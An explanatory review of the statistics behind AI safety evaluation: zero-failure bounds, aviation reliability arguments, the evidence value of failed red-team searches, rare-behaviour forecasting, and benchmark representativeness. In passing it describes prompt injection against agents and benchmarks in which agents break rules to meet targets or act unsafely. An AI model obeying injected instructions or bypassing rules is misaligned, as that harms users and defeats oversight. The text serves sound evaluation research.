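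| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 52–70% | 52–63% | 11–28% |
| AgentHarm | 13–19% | 6–10% | 12–20% |
| ToolSafety | 42–78% | 6–30% | 10–35% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the gap as more than 20%, though every AgentHarm result was below that. SafeAudit left more unsafe cases than two simpler ways of generating them in 31 of the 36 comparisons. In most environments, more than half of its remaining unsafe cases involved a kind of failure missing from the benchmark. These agents run on old models, and the rate was lower with GPT-5, at 7% to 13% in five Agent-SafetyBench environments, compared with 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B.

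The generating prompt asks for cases that simple rules would not block and tells the model to pressure the agent into skipping its checks, so the uncovered rate is not a failure rate in use. It is also not the share of all unsafe situations that a benchmark misses, which Chen and colleagues say nobody can measure because the possibilities are unbounded. The rate also depends on how well the agent follows rules, which would explain much of the difference between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B on the same benchmark. The judge is wrong about 8.5% of the time, so GPT-5's figures are hard to distinguish from judging errors.

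Chance may also lower the rate. If an agent's behaviour varies between runs, a case on which it is unsafe 90% of the time has a 72% chance of being safe at least once in 12 reruns, even if the rules have no effect. SafeAudit would then drop the case. The audit is best read as a list of failures that the benchmarks missed, and even a few hundred are enough to refute a claim that a benchmark covers its environment.

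### What a clean run proves

A covering array can in principle prove more than any random sample. If the list of factors is complete, every failure depends on at most t of them, and the same values always produce the same result, then a clean run through an array of strength t proves that there are no failures, with no margin or probability of error. Conventional software sometimes comes close to these conditions. For an assistant, the company can be sure only that each listed combination occurred at least once and that the response passed.

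Random variation violates the third condition. If the assistant invents citations in 30% of Finnish searches, a single test of that combination has a 70% chance of passing. The company would need to run one test 29 times without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the test's failure rate is below 10%, and the result would apply only to that exact prompt. Thousands of prompts share the same ten values. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, call treating them as interchangeable a uniformity hypothesis. They argue that a coverage measure for robots is convincing only if theory or experience supports this hypothesis.

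Variation also makes a failure harder to trace. If only test D in the table fails, the fault could lie in any of its 45 pairs. For a deterministic program, the five passing tests rule out 30 of these, leaving 15 to test further. If an assistant fails intermittently, a passing test doesn't rule out any pair for certain.

An incomplete list is harder to notice. Alexander and colleagues describe a robot vehicle whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Testers who take their values from the software will test all three but never snow. Lanus and Freeman extend the point to AI generally, because developers often leave its requirements implicit in the training data and may not know beforehand which conditions affect it. Adding a factor takes little effort once someone has thought of it, but nothing in the array shows that one is missing.

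The six clean tests also don't establish a failure rate. They are not a random sample of use, because the array sets each factor to "yes" in half its tests, however common that value is among users. Even if they were a random sample, six tests without a failure would show only that the rate is below 39%.

Testers can reply that enumeration is meant to find faults that random sampling rarely finds. Suppose that three of the company's ten factors each apply to 1% of prompts, independently, and that the assistant gives dangerous advice when all three apply. Only one prompt in a million has all three, so a random suite of 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one. An array of 12 tests can cover every combination of values for any three of ten yes-or-no factors, so it is certain to include a prompt with all three. If the assistant fails on that combination only 30% of the time, the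 array still has a 30% chance of exposing the fault, compared with 0.3% for the random suite.

The company can also combine the two methods with almost no extra work by adding the 12 tests to its 10,000 random prompts, as long as it leaves those 12 out when it calculates the rates. Alexander and colleagues likewise recommend situation coverage as one check among several. They warn against letting a computer generate tests solely to satisfy a coverage measure, because such tests can cover every listed element while being too easy to reveal a fault.

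## Why rare failures need more tests than a suite can hold

If users send the company's assistant ten million prompts a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts will occur about 1,000 times a day. That may be tolerable for wrong dates but not for dangerous medical advice. A random suite of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such failure. The company can use enumeration to include a rare situation on purpose if someone has listed the factors that define it, but otherwise it depends on sampling.

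If a system passes about 3/p test items without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below p (the zero-failure bound). Certifying a rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many items.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean items for one property | Clean items for 100 properties at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 757 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7,598 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 76,000 |
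| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 7.6 million |

Testing 100 properties instead of one takes only 2.5 times as many items, because the properties share the same items, but ruling out a failure that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as many. To rule out failure rates of 1 in 10,000 for all 100 properties, the company would need nearly eight times its 10,000 items.

Estimating a rare failure rate takes even more test items than showing that it is below a given limit. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate requires about 100 observed failures, which takes about a million items if the rate is 1 in 10,000. OpenAI simulates deployment with realistic prompts to estimate how often its models misbehave, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method also loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

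### The argument from aircraft software

Reliability engineers debated this in the early 1990s about flight-control software. Civil aviation authorities wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from critical equipment. That figure is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

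Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once every ten billion hours, or more than a million years. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. To distinguish the system reliably from one ten times worse, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years.

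Testers usually fix the faults they find, so the trend of improvement might predict how reliable the software will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% of inputs over six stages of bug removal. On the fitted trend, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter. At ten inputs per second, the aircraft requirement allows about three failures in 10^15 inputs. The trend would reach that level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

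Littlewood and Strigini asked what an engineer should believe after a test with no failures. Suppose the engineer starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, after 10,000 prompts without a failure, the company's assistant has an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 without one and about a 1% chance of getting through the next million.

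To conclude more, the engineer needs other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual kinds are weak. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, similar reasoning gives the eleventh an 11/12, or 92%, chance of being reliable enough. This assumes the new system resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar software systems are. Combining a good record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the aircraft requirement.

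Both papers are about confirming reliability before use. Neither shows that software can't be that reliable, and neither sets a universal limit on what can be confirmed. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected that later writers had credited them with fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What an engineer can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

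An AI assistant is easier to test than an aircraft in that the tests can take less time. Time was the main obstacle in aviation, but Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and process each test quickly. For a system that receives one input a day in service and takes a tenth of a second per test, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. The company can likewise run thousands of prompts in parallel, so 76,000 short prompts may be affordable, though 76,000 agent tasks of several hours each are probably not.

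Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but that the doubt is then about whether the test environment and the checker are correct. A grader that wrongly flags one sound answer in 1,000 would raise about 76 false alarms per property over 76,000 answers. People would have to review all of them before the company could say the run had no failures.

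### What a clean suite is worth at each failure rate

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks. The preprint comes from the research group at APIsec, a security company. Kaur claims no new mathematics, but aims to work out which conclusions a clean result supports and to counter the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

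The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with the failure rate shown produces no harmful outputs on a suite. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items, and the largest of the eight suites in the comparison has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
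| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts is thus more likely than not to pass a 520-item suite without a failure. These figures assume that the items are independent, so a suite with many near-duplicates is less likely to catch a rare failure. They also account only for sample size, and not for the measurable difference Kaur found between benchmark prompts and ordinary queries.

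To see how far a clean result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. For 520 items and p = 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. For p = 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%. With the company's 10,000 items, the probability falls to under 1% for p = 1 in 1,000, but only to 38% for p = 1 in 10,000.

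The same formula gives the lowest rate at which a budget of N items can provide a chosen amount of evidence. If a clean result must multiply the odds by τ or less, the boundary is approximately

p = −ln τ / (N(1 − r)),

where r is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 0.5. For a result that only halves the odds (τ = 0.5), the boundary is about 1 in 72,000 with 100,000 items and 1 in 7,200 with 10,000. Below it, Kaur argues, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The boundary depends on the budget, however, and an evaluator who can afford ten times as many items moves it tenfold. The choice of r = 0.5 matters less. If the alternative is a flawless model (r = 0), the number of items needed falls by half but still grows as 1/p.

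Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of wrong decision would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start even. The company should then release the model only if the clean result cuts those odds to 1 in 100. That takes 915 items for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. The company's suite is just large enough to meet this standard for failures as common as 1 in 1,000.

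According to Kaur, when a failure rate of 1 in 100 is compared with a lower rate, a clean run of 520 items is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. A model that fails 1 time in 100 should fail about five times on the suite, so even a run with one failure is evidence for the lower rate, and a clean run is stronger evidence for it. One failure counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 1 in 375, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run only when that rate is below about 1 in 750. A reproduced failure also proves that the model can produce the output, a possibility that no clean run can rule out.

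### Forecasting failures from near misses

The zero-failure bound treats all clean answers alike, although the assistant may have come much closer to failing on some prompts than on others. If the company sent each prompt many times, it might find that one never leads to dangerous advice while another does once in 200 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures at volumes of use far larger than the test. Most of them work at Anthropic.

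They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many responses or, for one specific wording, from the probabilities the model assigns to those words. They then convert each probability q to the score −ln(−ln q), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that, for example, one query in a million will exceed. They use a straight line because the top scores approach one for many distributions. This result comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in large samples.

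Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
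| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

The worst of the company's 1,000 test queries produced the behaviour only about once in 10,000 attempts, but the company would expect the worst of a million queries to produce it about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared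 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. But they drew at least 100 responses per query, so a forecast from 1,000 queries used at least 100,000 responses, more than the 76,000 in the zero-failure calculation.

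The largest deployments in these tests were only about a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would take billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales. Butler and Finelli had warned against this kind of extrapolation. They argued that experiments at moderate reliability can show that a model is wrong, but can't show that it stays right where failures are too rare to observe.

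The forecast also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Even if the distribution stays the same, a small sample can miss a rare kind of query. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an unusually dangerous kind, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. A million prompts in use would include about 100, and a line fitted only to ordinary prompts gives no information about them.

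In an outside test, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models tested, which is the dangerous direction for an error. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

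Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer would have to use this method during training, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and predicted the worst results on 70% of these queries (the deployment set) from the other 30% (the evaluation set). This was an easier test because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and a random split leaves paraphrases of nearly every request in both.

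### Searching where failures are likely

Random sampling wastes most tests on prompts that the assistant handles well. If failures cluster, the company can test more heavily where they are likely and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose the assistant fails on 9% of prompts of a troublesome kind, which make up one in 1,000 prompts, and on one in 100,000 of all others. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a random suite of 10,000 prompts would contain about one failure. If the company instead draws half of its 10,000 prompts from the troublesome kind, it will see about 450 failures. The suite contains 500 times as many of these prompts as ordinary use does, so to estimate failures in ordinary use, the company counts each failure as 1/500. Together they count as 0.9, close to the one failure expected in 10,000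 ordinary prompts.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, automated the search for versions of school mathematics problems that models often fail. They took problem templates and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their program begins by sampling all values equally, then repeatedly shifts towards the values that appear in failures. For one template and model, random sampling needed 156 times as many responses as their program to reach the same precision. In another case, it needed less than four times as many.

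The program needs some failures to learn from. If a batch contains none, the program leaves the sampling distribution unchanged, so at first the search is no faster than random sampling. Kim and colleagues reported results only for templates on which they had observed enough failures. They also had a complete list of the values to vary and a correct answer for every problem, whereas the company has neither for most of its 100 properties.

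Estimates from a directed search can also miss failures outside the trouble spots. In the company's example, the 5,000 ordinary prompts contain such a failure in about one run in 20, so the estimate is usually about 10% too low. When one does appear, it counts double and the estimate is almost three times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the search neglects an important group of failures, the correction factors can become so large that the estimate is unstable or collapses.

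The search can also work within a response. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift more of the sampling to partly written responses that appear more likely to end in the failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

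### When a failed search counts as evidence

Red teams, people or programs that try to make a system misbehave, often report that they searched hard and found nothing. Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss common failures by looking at the wrong kind of input or by stopping at a poor solution, and can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. Red-team results are therefore hard to interpret whether or not the search finds a failure.

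Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to such searches. Let q₁ be the chance that the search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. A failed search then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

The table applies this to some invented values, starting from a 50% probability that the model is unsafe.

| Chance of success on an unsafe model | Chance of success on an acceptable model | Probability of "unsafe" after one failed search |
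|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 48% |

With the values in the top row, one failed search provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean items for distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. But a failed search is weak evidence if the search almost always succeeds, even on acceptable models, or if it rarely succeeds on any model. Interpreting a red team's failures therefore requires knowing its success rate against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

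To estimate q₁, an evaluator must run the same search on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches find the behaviour in them.

The control runs are a small sample. If a search succeeds in five out of five independent runs, the evaluator can conclude at 95% confidence only that q₁ is above 55%. Showing that q₁ is above 90% takes 29 successes in 29 runs. Each run must start afresh, with a different operator or random seed and no shared results, so a hundred prompts in which a tester builds on earlier answers count as one run.

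The control must also be about as hard to search as the model under test. If developers trained the control to misbehave openly, a search may find the behaviour there every time and still miss it in a model that shows it only in unusual circumstances. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because the evaluator needs a model already known to be acceptable. When no such model exists, Kaur recommends using an upper bound on q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence the failed search provides.

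## Whether benchmark items represent the situations of use

The sampling bounds assume that the company drew its test prompts at random from the target population. Few benchmark authors do anything similar. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 experts then reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

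Authors wrote at least some items by hand in 43.3% of these benchmarks, reused items from older benchmarks in 42.6% and generated items with a language model in 31.2%. At least 27% relied partly on whatever datasets were easy to obtain. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and those authors drew from a collection they had defined themselves, such as informal passages from an index of research papers. (These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate.)

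Convenient items can differ from real ones in ways that affect the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score does not predict how it will do with larger numbers.

### Which population a benchmark score describes

A benchmark score can have a valid error bar, but what the error bar means depends on which population of questions it refers to. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and a model always answers the same 250 correctly and the other 250 incorrectly. Its accuracy on the benchmark is 50%, with no uncertainty. The estimate of its accuracy over all similar questions has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and running the same 500 questions again would not reduce that error.

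Keller and colleagues estimated both kinds of accuracy for 22 models on three benchmarks. The usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model, which treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw, gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

Their statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST describes two tasks, word problems about small tables of data and judgments of whether arguments are logically valid, on which a group of AI models scored about 83% on average. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more between table questions than between logic questions. An evaluator using the table task would therefore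 gain more from adding new questions than from repeating the same ones.

Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. For a benchmark of chemistry exam questions, the interval does not account for how those questions differ from what working chemists ask an assistant. For hand-written items, the wider population is roughly all the items that the same people might have written, which is not the population of questions an assistant receives in deployment.

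### Why a clean suite alone puts no limit on failures in use

Let the suite's items come from a distribution Q, and the prompts in use from a distribution P. Kaur points out that a clean result on items from Q puts no upper limit on the failure rate under P unless a further assumption links the two distributions.

To prove this, suppose the assistant fails on every prompt with an attached spreadsheet and on no others. If one prompt in a million under Q has a spreadsheet, a suite of 10,000 items has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the assistant passes every item. But Q does not determine how common spreadsheets are in use. At an accountancy firm they might come with 99% of prompts, and the assistant would then fail 99% of the time. For any limit below 100%, there is a possible P under which the failure rate exceeds it. A larger suite does not help, because the share of spreadsheets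 under Q could be zero, and the assistant would then pass even an infinite suite.

Conversely, an assistant that fails half the items in a suite might almost never fail in use, if users rarely send prompts like the ones it fails.

### Two links between a suite and its use

One way to link the distributions is to limit the distance between them. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of prompts. It equals the sum of the differences in probability over all prompts that are more common under P than under Q.

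Let h(x) be the chance that the assistant fails on prompt x. The failure rate in use minus the failure rate under Q is the sum, over all prompts, of

(P(x) − Q(x)) × h(x).

Since h(x) is between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the assistant always fails on prompts that are more common in use and never fails on the others. It then equals the total variation distance, so

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate under Q + total variation distance.

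The other link is a cap on how much more frequent any prompt is in use than in the suite. If P(x) is at most M times Q(x) for every prompt, each prompt contributes at most M times as much to the failure rate in use as it does to the rate under Q. Therefore

failure rate in use ≤ M × failure rate under Q.

The table applies both links to three invented cases. In each, the company has run 299 items without a failure, which puts the failure rate under Q below 1% at 95% confidence. The cases assume that prompts of the same kind are alike in the suite and in use.

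| Kind of prompt that differs | Share of suite | Share of use | Distance | M | Limit from distance | Limit from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 20% | 2% | 18 points | 1.2 | 19% | 1.2% |
| Medical emergencies | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2 | 1.1% | 2% |
| Attached spreadsheets | 0% | 3% | 3 points | unlimited | 4% | none |

The distance counts every mismatch, including the harmless one in the first row, where the suite has more legal questions than it needs. The cap depends only on what the suite under-represents, so a company unsure about future use can keep M low by including plenty of every kind of prompt it expects. But if even one kind of prompt is missing from the suite, M is infinite, while the distance still gives a limit.

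Each link also affects the number of items needed. The distance is the same for every property, so it adds the same number of points to all 100 of the company's limits and needs no correction for multiple properties. Testing more items doesn't reduce the distance, so a distance of 3 points rules out any certificate below 3%. With a cap of M, the company needs about M times as many clean items. If M is 10, showing that the rate in use is below 1% requires showing that the rate under Q is below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean items instead of 299.

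Both links require some knowledge of P. Exact prompts seldom repeat, so the company can't estimate how often each one will occur. It has to group prompts into kinds and assume that, within each kind, the assistant fails as often on the suite's prompts as on users' prompts. Critics of benchmarks doubt this assumption in particular. A bar-exam question and a tenant's complaint about a landlord both concern the law, but an assistant may handle them very differently.

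### Comparing safety benchmarks with real queries

Kaur used two measures of similarity to compare two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first measure, TF-IDF, compares the words in two prompts and gives more weight to unusual words. The second compares lists of numbers produced by a small neural network, which gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.

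| Average similarity | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to real queries. The benchmarks also differed from the queries on two measures of the distance between whole collections. They were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so using both does not show an evaluator the full range of use.

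Kaur cautions that ordinary queries are only part of what a deployed assistant receives, which also includes requests for harmful help and deliberate attacks. A set of adversarial prompts may differ greatly from ordinary queries but closely resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking whether it does would take a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

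An evaluator also can't convert the similarity figures into a distance or a cap of the kind defined above, because items in any narrow collection resemble one another more than they resemble items in a broad one. Even in a random sample of all the harmful requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests would probably resemble one another more than they resembled the average query. The comparison is good evidence that a failure rate on AdvBench is not a failure rate in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how different the two rates are.

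### Whether the score measures the property in the claim

Even a random sample of real prompts can support the wrong conclusion if the scored property differs from the one in the claim. Suppose the company's grader marks a citation as false only when the cited work does not exist. The grader would then pass an answer that cites a real court judgment for something the court never held. The measured rate would accurately estimate how often the assistant invents sources, but it would not support an announcement that the assistant "cites sources accurately", which also requires the sources to say what the assistant attributes to them.

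Psychologists call this question construct validity, an idea they developed for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. For an AI benchmark, Bean and colleagues separate the phenomenon being measured, the task and the scoring metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The score supports a claim about reasoning only if the word problems test that reasoning and exact matching is a sound way to score the answers. In 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, models had to reply in a structured format such as JSON, so a model might reason correctly and still fail because of its formatting. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills such as formatting separately.

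Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made an influential early version of this criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, which concerned systems that have long since been replaced. They examined ImageNet, which tests image recognition, and GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test language understanding. They traced such benchmarks to the 1980s, when researchers increasingly shared test sets for speech recognition and machine translation. Those tests closely resembled the work people wanted the systems to do. Researchers presented later benchmarks as measures of general abilities, but assembled them from "samples of convenience".

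Raji and colleagues argued from case studies and did not count how common the problem was, but their main point also applies to current suites. A phrase such as "general language understanding" does not specify a set of situations or how often each occurs, so nobody can draw a random sample from it.

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the 445 benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark may be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity, so these figures describe what the papers reported, not the share of benchmarks that mislead.

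### Reviews of safety benchmarks

Safety claims require another inference, from a model's output to harm in the world. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes a chain of proxies in which benchmark developers turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts, then turn the responses into scores. Researchers have rarely checked how a toxicity score, for example, relates to harm, so halving the score may not halve the harm users suffer.

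Their counts, which they call indicative rather than exact, show how far the usual test is from use:

| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed, predefined set of data | 186 |
| Tests only known risks with known triggers | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 |
| Tests single exchanges only | 143 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Looks for entirely unforeseen risks | 2 |

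The sampling bounds require two of these features, a fixed set and a pass-or-fail score, and a rate can be useful without a measure of severity if the property is narrow enough. The reliance on single exchanges is a more serious problem for an assistant, because users hold conversations with it. M is infinite for a failure that needs ten turns to develop, because a suite of single prompts contains no examples of it.

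Tests of agents have a similar problem with their environments. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks from 2023 to early 2026. It classified 34 as running in sandboxes, which are isolated and often simplified environments. Of the other six, four used real tools inside software containers, one used a language model to imitate the tools, and one ran on live systems. In 26 of the 40, agents had only a small, fixed set of tools. The review found no benchmark whose developers had checked its results against records of real incidents.

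Some researchers argue that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. In one containerised benchmark, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to. In another benchmark, where a language model simulated the environment, the safest agent had a failure rate of 23.9%. But the two benchmarks used different tasks and agents, so the environment may not explain the difference.

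Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of these benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement was 0.10, no better than chance. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks test different risks. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, while ODCV-Bench measures whether agents break rules to meet a target. A company's claim that its agent is safe could therefore be true in only one of these senses.

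The two remaining benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, gave opposite results even though both test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Li and colleagues report that attacks against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 100% of the time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. They attribute the AgentDojo result to real vulnerability in capable agents that follow every instruction.

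The same pattern could appear if the AgentDojo scores were reversed by mistake. Reversing them again would make Grok 4.20 the least safe model on AgentDojo, as it already is on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. InjecAgent adds little to the comparison because 10 of the 12 models had no failures on its 50 cases. Until someone repeats the test, it is weak evidence that safety benchmarks contradict one another.

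### Restoring the link for a stated population

Most of this criticism concerns how people have built suites so far. A company that already has users can do better by drawing items at random from a definite population, such as all prompts that customers sent in September. The sampling bounds then hold for that population without needing a distance or a cap.

Stratified sampling makes this more efficient. The company divides September's prompts into kinds, draws a random sample within each, and weights the results by each kind's share of use. Suppose again that legal questions are 2% of use and that the assistant invents citations in 10% of legal answers and 1% of others. A simple random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about 200 legal questions, so the standard error of the legal rate would be 2.1 points. If the company instead draws 2,000 legal questions and 8,000 others, that standard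 error falls to 0.7 points, while the standard error of the overall rate stays at 0.11 points.

A company can also reweight a suite it already has, but this works badly when the suite contains few items of a common kind. Suppose programming questions make up 10% of use but only 10 of the 10,000 items in a suite. Each of those items must then count 100 times. If failure rates are similar for all kinds of prompt, the weighted suite gives about as much information as 925 random prompts.

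Yu and colleagues reweight safety benchmark results by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, another public collection of conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity, about twice the rate. After weighting, the model would fail to refuse a request about self-harm once in about 91,000 queries and one involving hate or toxicity once in about 14,600, about six times as often. This corrects for how often each topic comes up, but still assumes that real requests on a topic resemble the benchmark's.

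OpenAI's simulated deployments are more direct, because a new model writes the next response in real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares the misbehaviour rates predicted this way with the rates after release, for 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and release. The analysis was retrospective for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecast without seeing the outcome. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

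That correlation is encouraging, but it gives no margin of error for any single rate. When some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, predictions can be wrong by a factor of two or three and still correlate strongly with the outcomes. It is more informative to compare the simulation with a simpler forecast, that each rate will stay the same as in the previous release. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a company most needs a warning.

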